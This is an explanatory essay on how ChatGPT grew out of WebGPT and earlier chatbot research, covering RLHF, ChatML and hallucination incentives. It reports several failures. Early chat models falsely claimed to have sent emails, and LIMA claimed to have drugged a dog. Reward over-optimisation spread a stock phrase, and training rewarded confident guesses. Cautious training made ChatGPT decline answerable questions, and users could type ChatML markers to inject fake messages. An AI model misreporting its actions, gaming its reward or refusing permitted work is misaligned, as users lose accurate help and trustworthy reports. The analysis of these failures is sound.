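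The Verge was probably describing a later version of WebGPT. Schulman said that after the first version, the team started work on a chat assistant with browsing as one of its features. Murati recalled that they pursued dialogue first with GPT-3 and then with GPT-3.5. These accounts suggest that a conversational successor to WebGPT existed before the team settled on GPT-3.5, and people at OpenAI could easily have kept calling it WebGPT. Schulman himself introduced WebGPT to Patel as "a project looking at chat", before explaining that it was more about answering questions using the web.

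The phrase in The Verge is also the reporter's own, not a quotation. Christina Kim, one of the people interviewed, had worked on WebGPT and would have known the difference between the two versions of the project, but that distinction is easily lost in an article about a product launch. The published paper is much better evidence of how the first version worked.

### Why browsing faded

The chat assistant kept WebGPT's browser for a while. Schulman told Patel that the team eventually played it down because the model's internal knowledge was so good, and browsing "wasn't the most interesting thing about it". OpenAI had started the WebGPT project because an earlier model was unreliable on facts, and the assistant ran on the newer GPT-3.5.

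Expense may also have been a reason not to use browsing, although Schulman didn't mention it. The best WebGPT system could issue up to 100 commands in each of its 64 attempts, or 6,400 commands for one question. A chat assistant could have made a single attempt, but it would still have had to read several web pages before replying, and users might have had to wait for an answer to every follow-up question.

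Schulman's explanation covers only part of what browsing was for. A model that has absorbed more facts needs to look up fewer of them, but it still lacks information about events after its training and gives readers no source to check. A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Schulman himself had told Chauhan that looking things up would be really useful "at the very least for current events". He also doubted that anyone would want to pack all human knowledge into a model's parameters. Murati still hoped to bring browsing back after the release, to provide fresh information and citations and to reduce hallucinations.

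## What people expected of chatbots before ChatGPT

Turning WebGPT into a conversational assistant meant building a chatbot, and chatbots had a poor reputation in 2022. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, people who had worked on it told The Verge that they had seen it as a risky bet, in a field that regarded chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents. They may have overstated the risk in hindsight, but their account can be checked against other companies' papers and public demonstrations.

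### Google's Meena and LaMDA

Schulman told Patel that Google's chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, were really good at chat. But judging by the examples in the papers, he thought they were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character. They weren't "so functional" that one could help him refactor his code (reorganise it without changing what it does).

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Meena learned to predict each message from up to seven messages before it.

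Labelers judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. A chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of its replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Judging only whether replies made sense would have been a poor test, because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Its replies were never specific, so its score was 35%. In free conversation Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots.

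The researchers also found that these scores closely tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the replies being predicted, and the sum runs over all of them. Meena's perplexity of 10.2 means that its predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Labelers also gave higher scores to versions of Meena that predicted people's messages better. That gave Google a way to make a chatbot more human-like, but a chatbot that imitates people chatting on social media well isn't necessarily useful.

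In one published conversation, Meena wrote that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard". When asked why it liked the ocean, it once replied that it had moved to Hawaii and was studying marine biology. These are lively replies from a program that imitates people, but an assistant shouldn't claim to be studying for a degree. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their fixed set of test conversations left out questions such as how fast a cheetah is or what 1 + 1 equals.

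LaMDA is harder to fit into Schulman's description. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters, trained on 1.56 trillion words using slightly more computing than GPT-3. Half of the material was dialogue from public forums, an eighth was from programming sites, and the rest was Wikipedia and other web pages. The researchers chose this mixture so that the model would be good at dialogue but could still do other things, such as writing code.

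They then fine-tuned LaMDA with labelers' judgments, which improved all of its main scores:

| Score | What it measures | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Replies that make sense in the conversation | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | Replies that are specific to the conversation | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | Replies that are witty, insightful, unexpected or likely to catch someone's attention | 15.8% | 25.7% |
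| Safety | Replies that break none of Google's safety objectives | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Groundedness | Replies that a known source supports, as a share of those with claims about the world | 57.9% | 73.2% |
| Informativeness | Replies with claims about the world that a known source supports, as a share of all replies | 41.3% | 62.3% |

LaMDA produced several candidate replies and rated them itself. The program discarded any that seemed unsafe and ranked the others by this formula, in which each P is LaMDA's estimate of the probability that a reply has the quality in brackets:

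3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The formula contains no term for whether the reply helps the user. But LaMDA also learned to check its draft replies with a search system, a calculator and a translator. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career had ended by her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA ran two searches, dropped the claim and instead mentioned her work in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source. This checking accounts for about a third of the improvement in groundedness, and the earlier fine-tuning for quality and safety accounts for the rest.

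OpenAI's WebGPT, published a month earlier, also addressed factual accuracy, but LaMDA did so within a conversation. Schulman's description leaves out LaMDA's work on accuracy, but it fits the two applications Google tested, in which LaMDA recommended music or taught facts about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain. Labelers judged 91% of its messages as Mount Everest to be in character and 65% to be helpful. About 30% contained facts that no known source supported.

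LaMDA could also write simple code. In one conversation it wrote a short Python function to reverse a piece of text, but when the user asked for a C++ version, it left out the function that would do the reversing. Schulman was therefore right to doubt that LaMDA could do his programming work, though Google had aimed for more than fun. Outsiders had little to judge by except the published examples, because Google had released neither model, as Shuster, Xu and colleagues noted in *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

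### What happened when chatbots met the public

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot from Meta with 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Meta had fine-tuned it on existing datasets, which included factual questions and conversations between people playing assigned characters. For each message, it decided whether to search the web and whether to consult its notes from earlier in the conversation, such as "I have a black cat". Shuster and colleagues put it on a website open to adults in the United States. They argued that conversations with paid workers may not reflect what the public wants, so a chatbot should learn from its actual users.

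The site opened on Friday 5 August 2022. By Monday, Bloomberg News (2022) had reported that the chatbot claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Bloomberg also mentioned Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had taken offline within 48 hours in 2016 after it began praising Hitler.

Meta had expected some trouble. Visitors had to acknowledge that the demonstration was "for research and entertainment purposes only" and could make untrue or offensive statements, according to Meta AI (2022). The company defended its decision to launch, as Meyer (2022) reported in *Fortune*. According to company figures in GovTech's *How long did it take for Meta’s new chatbot to start spewing misinformation?*, 0.11% of replies across 260,000 conversations had been flagged as inappropriate. Even with only one reply per conversation, that low rate would mean nearly 290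 flagged replies, and a few would be enough for a news story.

Meta's next public demonstration went worse. *Galactica* (2022) presents a language model trained on curated scientific writing and meant to organise scientific knowledge. The model wasn't strictly a chatbot, but it did well on some tests. It scored 20.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size. But according to Gizmodo, the text it wrote for visitors included a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The team paused the demonstration on 17 November, three days after announcing it, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

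A Meta spokesperson said that Galactica was "not a source of truth", while the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the Twitter abuse his colleagues had received. On 29 November, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) called Galactica's output "alarmingly plausible nonsense" in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next day.

The Verge lists Galactica among the team's worries. People mostly objected to the false science Galactica wrote, so their criticism is poor evidence against the chat format. But because ChatGPT also made things up, OpenAI had good reason to expect similar criticism.

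Earlier in 2022, OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, and The Verge reports that it generated "virtually no buzz". The article doesn't describe what the chatbot did or which model it used, so the audience may have been unimpressed by that particular system rather than by chatbots in general. They may also not have had a chance to type their own questions, and being able to try ChatGPT was a large part of its appeal.

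BlenderBot 3 and Galactica had attracted a lot of attention, nearly all of it hostile, while the Build demonstration had attracted almost none. According to The Verge, the ChatGPT team expected its own release to meet either total indifference or active contempt.

### Assistants for safety research

Anthropic had meanwhile built a chatbot for a different purpose, to study how to make AI helpful, honest and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes how users could send it any text, including documents and code, and choose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic used this open format because a system that accepts any request can fail in many ways, and the researchers wanted to see as many of these failures as possible.

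The first version needed no training on conversations. The researchers gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt with 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the models continued in the same manner. With this prompt, the models did better on about 200 of the researchers' own test comparisons, and the largest models lost little ability on other tasks. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the two largest.

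So long a prompt filled more than half of the text that the models could take in at once. The researchers therefore also trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there, by minimising:

L(θ) = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

C is the prompt and X is ordinary text from a large collection. p₀ gives the original model's predictions with the prompt in front of the text, and p gives the new model's predictions without it. θ stands for the new model's parameters. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions match and grows as they differ more. Labelers preferred replies from the model with the actual prompt about 53% of the time.

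In December 2021, Anthropic published a paper by Askell and colleagues whose definition of helpfulness included asking "relevant follow-up questions" when the assistant needs more information. In 2024, Schulman gave clarifying questions like these as one of his two reasons for chat. OpenAI's WebGPT paper, published the same month as Anthropic's, made no such argument.

Anthropic later trained an assistant with RLHF. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to chat with a model about any task that involved text. At each turn, the workers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. In separate conversations, the workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on the resulting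 comparisons, about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Training with these reward models improved the larger assistants on almost all standard language tests but made small models worse. OpenAI had found that training InstructGPT to follow instructions made it worse at some other tasks, an effect known as an alignment tax. Anthropic's result suggested that a company could turn a large model into a conversational assistant without this loss.

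Bai and colleagues said they chose dialogue because it was intuitive and familiar, and because nearly any task with text can take place in a conversation. They wanted a familiar task because they thought human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. Schulman's 2024 remark about the helpful robot is similar. The argument was in print seven months before ChatGPT's release, so it is less likely that he invented it to explain a success. This doesn't show that the argument influenced OpenAI at the time.

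Anthropic's data give only mixed support to the argument that conversation makes good behaviour obvious to everyone. The company mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, and its researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers, who had detailed instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two companies measured agreement between different groups of people and Anthropic did little to screen its workers. But if the argument were right, Anthropic's figure should have been higher.

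In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer questions and follow-up questions. They avoided small talk because it is harder to judge than whether a reply gave the user the information they wanted. They also divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings.

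DeepMind collected two kinds of data. In one task, people read an unfinished conversation and picked the best next message from several that Sparrow had written. In the other, they received a single rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the preferences and the rule violations, then used both in reinforcement learning. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of people's attempts to make it do so. When it answered a factual question with evidence from a web search, people judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

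Glaese and colleagues used dialogue because it lets users express what they want naturally and because it could eventually help people supervise AI systems, for instance by having a model argue for and against its own earlier answers. In a sample conversation about the International Space Station, a user asked "What do they do up there?" and Sparrow correctly took "they" to mean the astronauts, both in its search and in its answer. WebGPT would have received only the question, without the earlier conversation.

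### What OpenAI did differently

By September 2022, three other companies had combined a large language model, conversation and web search, and a fourth had used RLHF to train a general assistant. OpenAI's researchers knew of at least some of this work, since Schulman mentioned Sparrow in his interview with Chauhan. Chatbots were neglected as products, but they were an active area of research, and some of OpenAI's staff worried that a competitor would launch one first.

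OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help people with work, which was not the purpose of Meena or BlenderBot 3. Anthropic had the same aim for its assistant, and participants in its study could ask for help with documents or code. But the participants in the Anthropic and Sparrow studies were paid, whereas anyone who signed up could use ChatGPT.

The quality of the model probably mattered too, although none of these papers compares its chatbot with GPT-3.5. Schulman told Patel that his team was excited partly because they quickly found GPT-3.5 was good at helping with code, an ability he had found lacking in Google's examples. Putting a large model on a public website wasn't enough. BlenderBot 3 had as many parameters as GPT-3 and people could talk to it online, but within a weekend it was known mainly for its conspiracy theories.

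## How OpenAI trained a chat model on GPT-3.5

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in two paragraphs of its launch post. It named each step but didn't give the number of trainers, conversations or comparisons, although it had given similar figures for InstructGPT.

### From written conversations to a reward

OpenAI started with supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which human labelers, whom it called AI trainers, wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. The trainers could edit replies suggested by a model instead of writing from scratch. OpenAI mixed these conversations with InstructGPT's training data, which it had converted into dialogue.

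Trainers then chatted with the model. OpenAI chose one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. It trained a reward model on the rankings and used PPO, the same algorithm as for InstructGPT, to make high-scoring replies more likely. It repeated this process several times. Repeating it matters because a reward model learns only from replies that people have ranked, and an improved chat model makes different mistakes from its predecessor.

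For InstructGPT, the reward r(x, y) scored an answer y to a single prompt x. For ChatGPT, x was the whole conversation up to the chosen message. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, gets one for lasagne and writes back that they can't eat wheat. A ravioli recipe would have been a fine answer to the first message but is a bad one to the second. Trainers who had read the exchange would rank it low, and the reward model could learn from such rankings to take earlier messages into account.

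Trainers still ranked alternatives for only one reply at a time. OpenAI didn't describe any score for a whole conversation, so a reply's benefit later in the conversation could affect its ranking only if the trainers foresaw it.

### A conversation as one labeled text

A chat model still predicts the next token of one long text. The program that runs the model turns the conversation into that text and labels who wrote each part. OpenAI published its format for this text, called Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in March 2023, when it let developers use ChatGPT's model in their own programs.

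In ChatML, each message starts with an opening marker and a role, followed by its text and a closing marker. A "system" message carries the developer's instructions, a "user" message comes from the person, and an "assistant" message comes from the model. In OpenAI's example, the system message identifies the model as ChatGPT and includes the current date and an instruction to answer concisely.

Suppose a user asks what a Vietnamese wedding looks like, and after the model describes one, the user types "How long does it usually last?" The program sends the model a text containing the system message, the first question labeled "user", the description labeled "assistant", and the new question labeled "user". The text ends with an opening marker and the word "assistant". The most probable continuation of a text in this form is a reply to the latest question. The model writes that reply token by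 token until it produces a closing marker.

The probability of the reply depends on everything before it:

log p(reply) = Σ log p(wₜ | s, u₁, a₁, u₂, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here s is the system message, u₁ and u₂ are the user's two questions, a₁ is the model's description, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the new reply. Supervised fine-tuning increases this sum for replies that trainers wrote. WebGPT would have received only u₂. For the next message, the program rebuilds the whole text, which is now two messages longer.

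An instruction fits the same format. OpenAI's document shows the request "List off some good ideas:" as a conversation with one user message, followed by the start of the assistant's turn. OpenAI probably converted InstructGPT's data in much the same way. But the published format was an early version that the company was still changing, and the November 2022 model may have used a slightly different one.

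When a user sends the unfinished sentence about what Johnathan Silver brings back from the market, the closing marker after the last word also shows that the message is over, so the model has to reply to the sentence instead of finishing it. OpenAI didn't let developers ask the model to complete a partial message. The model still has to work out what the user wants, but it no longer has to work out whether to write as the user or as the assistant.

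GPT-3's customers had already written conversations as scripts, with a name before each line. In such a script, a user can type the chatbot's name and write a line that appears to come from it. ChatML instead marks messages with special tokens, which are separate from ordinary text. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tokens, according to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, and hoped they would eventually help a model distinguish a developer's instructions from text that a user had inserted. It also warned that developers who assembled the text by hand could let users type the markers themselves. Because OpenAI had trained on only a few system messages so far, examples in the user's messages influenced its models much more than system messages did.

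Later models depend more strictly on their format. OpenAI (2025) trained its gpt-oss models on a successor to ChatML and warned developers that the models would not work correctly without that format.

Putting every task into a conversation seems to have caused few problems in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* called the ChatGPT model the company's best for many tasks other than chat, and reported that early testers had switched from the instruction-following model text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts. This was an advertisement, and the new model was a tenth of the old price, which gave customers another reason to switch.

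### What labelers knew about helpful robots

Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data "had a big positive impact on ChatGPT". He gave no figure, and OpenAI published no comparison of GPT-3.5 trained with and without dialogue. Schulman gave the most detailed reasons for the improvement, but not until his interview with Patel in May 2024.

He started from the labelers' intuitive picture of a helpful robot. If that picture made their task clearer, they should have agreed more often, and agreement strengthens the training signal. In InstructGPT's method of training a reward model, if 60% of labelers prefer one reply to another, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the preferred reply about 0.4 points higher. If 90% prefer it, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2 points. A larger gap pushes the language model harder to change its behaviour, despite the penalty for drifting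 from its starting point.

This argument about the effect agreement would have is sound, but OpenAI gave no agreement rate for ChatGPT's trainers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they agreed more often than InstructGPT's labelers did.

Schulman also credited the labelers' shared picture with giving the model "a much more coherent personality". He told Patel that a base model can take on all kinds of personas, while later training aims at a specific one, a helpful assistant. Labelers working on instructions had no single character to aim at, since one prompt called for a sarcastic chatbot called Marv and another for a summary that a child could understand. In a chat, the same assistant handles both requests, and can take on Marv's persona when asked.

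A consistent character may also help a model in situations its training didn't cover. Schulman said that an assistant trained only on English conversations also behaves sensibly in Spanish, because it "latches onto the right, helpful persona". On his account, trainers don't need to demonstrate good behaviour in every language and on every subject if their examples all show the same character.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues provide some outside support in *LIMA* (2023), for which they fine-tuned a Meta language model on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform tone that they thought suited a helpful assistant, and often acknowledged the question before answering it. This consistent format generally improved the model in preliminary experiments, though they reported no numbers. Their explanation, that the opening words might help the model reason before it answers, does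 not involve personality.

The chat model improved more in some areas than in others. Schulman remembered that the instruction-following model OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT was good at writing and poetry, but not as good as the chat model at factual accuracy or knowing its limitations. That model is a closer comparison than the original InstructGPT, but this account also comes from memory, and Schulman gave no scores.

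### "As a language model trained by OpenAI"

Schulman told Patel that early versions of the chat model would falsely claim to be able to send an email or call an Uber, and that if a user asked for an email, the model would reply that it had sent one. A human assistant might truthfully write the same sentence, so a model that imitates assistants is likely to produce it too.

OpenAI stopped the model from claiming abilities it lacked by using a small set of examples in which it said it couldn't do something. Schulman thought there were about 30, though he wasn't sure. He said they worked even when mixed with all the other data, and that the model also stopped claiming abilities the examples didn't mention. If his memory is right, the model learned a general fact about the character it was playing, rather than a list of forbidden claims.

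LIMA shows what can happen without enough examples of this kind. A user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food. The model replied that it had used Benadryl, an allergy medicine, to quiet dogs before, even though Zhou and colleagues had removed first-person forum answers from its training data.

OpenAI instructed its labelers against such claims. Leike told Heaven that the model should make clear it was an AI system, and shouldn't assume an identity or claim abilities it didn't have. When a user asked for something the model wasn't supposed to do, the model had to write a refusal. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged from this training. Leike said nobody had explicitly put it in, but it was one of the things raters ranked highly.

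Agarwal agreed with Schulman that people bring their own idea of a good assistant to the task. OpenAI had given the raters a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but she said they also began to prefer replies that followed what they considered good practice, including not pretending to be something you're not.

In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was too wordy and kept restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed this to trainers' preference for longer, more thorough-looking answers and to over-optimisation, in which a model maximises its reward further than its designers intended. The two explanations are compatible. A trainer might reasonably reward the statement in reply to a question about the model's childhood memories. Reinforcement learning could then spread it to replies about cooking, because the reward model had learned to score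 it highly.

In a later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described this kind of training as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. OpenAI wants a helpful model, but it uses labelers' rankings as a proxy for helpfulness and the reward model's scores as a proxy for the rankings. The phrase did well in both the rankings and the scores without making most replies more helpful.

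ChatGPT overused the phrase from the start, according to the launch post, but the explanation that raters had favoured it comes from interviews three months later. Examples from after the launch are weaker evidence for that explanation because the model may have been repeating its instructions. By March 2023, the system message in OpenAI's published format described ChatGPT as "a large language model trained by OpenAI".

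### Inferring intent and correcting the model

Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth. These are separate advantages, because a model can infer intent from a single message, while a conversation lets the user easily correct it if it guesses wrong.

OpenAI's launch post illustrated the back-and-forth with a programming problem. A user pasted some code and wrote that it wasn't working as expected. ChatGPT asked what the code was for and whether this was all of it. The user replied that it was "just part of it", that an error never surfaced, and that they suspected the channel, a structure through which parts of the program pass messages. Using all of this, ChatGPT suggested that the program never closed the channel.

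The suggestion was wrong, because the second statement in the user's code schedules that channel to close when the function ends. ChatGPT had followed the conversation but misread the program. The user could have pointed this out in the next message, but only after checking the code, and someone who needed the help might not have noticed the mistake.

In another example from the launch post, OpenAI sent both models a single message asking about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT corrected the false premise, pointing out that Columbus had died in 1506. It then offered a fantasy the user might enjoy, describing what he might make of skyscrapers and smartphones if he came.

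ChatGPT had no earlier exchange to draw on when it answered this question, so the improvement must have come from its training or its newer base model. One example can't show which of these mattered. OpenAI also chose the example for an announcement, and it is the only side-by-side comparison with InstructGPT in the launch post.

### How imitation can teach a model to guess

Schulman told Heaven that factual errors were the team's biggest concern before release. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Schulman, 2023), a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, he argued that imitating human answers couldn't get rid of hallucinations and might cause some of them.

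The Decoder reported the argument that some hallucinations come from completing a pattern, for example when a model accepts a false premise, doesn't express its uncertainty or builds on an earlier mistake. InstructGPT's story about Columbus is an example. A long conversation gives a model more chances to build on its mistakes, because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Other hallucinations are wrong guesses.

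Schulman traced the guessing to supervised fine-tuning. He pictured a base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its original training text. Fine-tuning trains the model to turn those facts into answers. For example, a labeler might write the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already contains that fact, so it learns to answer from the facts it contains.

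Now suppose the labeler asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the film wasn't in the original training text, the model has no such fact to retrieve, and may instead learn to produce a plausible title when asked for one. Conversely, a labeler who writes "I don't know" for a fact the model has learned teaches it to withhold an answer. The labeler can't easily avoid either mistake, because nobody can look up which facts the model has learned.

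OpenAI had already made this point in the launch post. It said false answers were hard to fix partly because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, but the person writing the example relies on their own knowledge. This part of Schulman's account therefore predates ChatGPT's success, unlike his remarks about helpful robots.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers. If it guesses about things it hasn't learned, many of the guesses are wrong and score badly, while answers based on information it has learned score well. The model can learn to tell these situations apart if it has an internal signal that reflects how likely it is to be right. Schulman thought models had such a signal, at least for simple questions.

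Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing, worked through the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limited it to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. This excludes summarising and translating, where the text supplies the facts, and writing stories, where the model is supposed to invent them. He also noted that a model that never writes "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it, so training has to begin with some examples of admitting ignorance. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model when to do so.

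#### An illustration: when does answering pay?

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not values that OpenAI used. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.6 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. A model that maximises its score should therefore answer when it is more than 75% confident and otherwise admit that it doesn't know.

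The table shows the model's expected score on 100 questions if it is 95% confident about half of them and 30% confident about the rest, and its confidence is accurate.

| What the model does | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 questions | 62.5 | −50 |
| Answers only the 50 it is confident about | 47.5 | 40 |

If wrong answers lose no points, guessing is always worthwhile, but a penalty can make it better not to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives the general rule that a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper misprints it as 2. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same rule to commercial systems that answer from a collection of documents,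 using a penalty of 4 points, which sets the threshold at 80%.

A higher penalty can also make a model decline questions it would usually get right. At 9 points, for example, the threshold is 90%, so a model that is 85% confident will not answer. OpenAI reported this problem at the launch, saying that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.

#### What the labelers' rankings reward instead

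ChatGPT's training reward came from rankings rather than a scoring rule like this one. Rankings show that one answer is better than another but not by how much. The Decoder reported that Schulman saw this as a weakness, since a model needs fine distinctions to learn when to hold back.

Suppose labelers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 90% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of about 2.2 points in both cases. Compared with "I don't know", a wrong answer then lowers the reward as much as a right one raises it, so the chat model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. To raise that threshold to 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be three times the gain from a right one, and labelers would need to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer about 99.9% of the time.

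That assumes the labelers can tell the answer is wrong. If they can't, they may well prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance, which would reward the model for guessing however unsure it is. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Schulman similarly said in his talk that the training relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers make the labelers' job harder because they tend to mix true and false statements. Schulman gave the example of one error in a hundred lines of code.

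So Schulman's argument explains how a reward could reduce guessing, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's reward did.

#### Objections and later evidence

Some of Goldberg's readers also doubted the argument against imitation. One pointed to a chart in the InstructGPT paper in which models trained only to imitate labelers made things up less often than models also trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. Neither mentioned that the paper's hallucination rates come from tasks such as summarising, which Goldberg had excluded. The chart therefore neither refutes nor supports Schulman.

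Other readers asked why fine-tuning on the answer "Solo" wouldn't just add the film to the model's knowledge. Goldberg had accepted that the model might memorise that one answer, which would do no harm, but he worried about what it would learn about all the other questions. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of hallucinations and later raised it. That fits Schulman's warning, but suggests that the damage depends on how long the training goes on.

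Kalai and colleagues also explain why the problem persisted after ChatGPT's release. They examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants high scores on these tests has a reason to build a model that guesses. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

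Chat models are still weak at holding back when they should. *Wrong with Confidence*, published in November 2026, found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was some sign that an answer was wrong. A reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled 40.2% of the time.

Schulman told Patel that the chat models "automatically" behaved more sensibly about their own limitations, and that he became excited when he saw that straightforward methods could reduce blatant hallucination. He is known to have described only one test, telling Heaven that in OpenAI's "limited evaluations" before the launch, ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe than other models". OpenAI didn't publish the results in the launch post.

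### Would one round of written examples have been enough?

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to developers. Schulman replied that a developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close". He thought it would take several rounds of training, with either reinforcement learning or people editing the model's own replies, rather than a single round on examples that people had written.

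Like Leike, he thought imitation fails when people write something the model can't produce itself. Edited replies start from the model's own text, and they should also be less likely to contain facts it has never learned, although an editor can always add some. OpenAI's launch post supports this account, since it mentions both the suggestions trainers received and the repeated rounds of reinforcement learning.

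LIMA directly challenges the claim that one round wouldn't be enough. Zhou and colleagues trained a base model with 65 billion parameters once, on their 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest. People compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, including DaVinci003, OpenAI's instruction-following model trained with RLHF. They liked LIMA's answer at least as much as DaVinci003's 65% of the time, and at least as much as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

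"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge from its original training text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. If that is right, OpenAI may have needed less training than Schulman believed. But the researchers tested LIMA on single prompts, which made the task easier, and they acknowledged that it was less robust than a commercial product. An unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer. ChatGPT needed to be more robust because anyone could sign up to use it.

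### What happens when a model gets dialogue data

Zhou and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI never published. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations. The researchers held ten live conversations with the model and graded each reply. The model was surprisingly coherent and referred to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to do what the user asked within three exchanges.

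They then trained a new version from the same base model, with 30 conversations added to the original examples. They wrote ten of these themselves and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. Ten more live conversations, based on the same prompts, gave these results:

| Measure | Without dialogues | With 30 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Replies graded excellent | 45.2% | 76.1% |
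| Replies that failed | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

In one conversation, the user asked the model, as a scientist who had just invented a time machine, where it would go first. The original LIMA chose the Moon landing of 1969. When the user asked it to turn this into a fictional essay, it began by repeating its answer almost word for word. The new version chose ancient Egypt and, given the same request, wrote a story that included a meal of flat bread, dates and goat cheese. It gave the story a title about ancient astronauts, and when the user objected that the story had nothing to do with astronauts, the model agreed.

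When each conversation was judged as a whole, the new version was significantly better in seven and tied in three. If the dialogues had made no difference, the chance of all seven favouring it would be less than 1%. Still, ten conversations are very few, and the researchers graded their own models' replies.

The experiment supports Fedus's remark about the conversational data more directly than anything OpenAI has released, because the two versions differed only in the added dialogues. It also suggests that a small amount of dialogue can be enough, which makes Schulman's memory of using about 30 examples to fix false claims more believable. It can't show how large the effect was for ChatGPT, which had a different base model and an unknown number of conversations, and was also trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers also didn't test whether dialogue data improves a model's answers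 to single questions, as Schulman believed it did.

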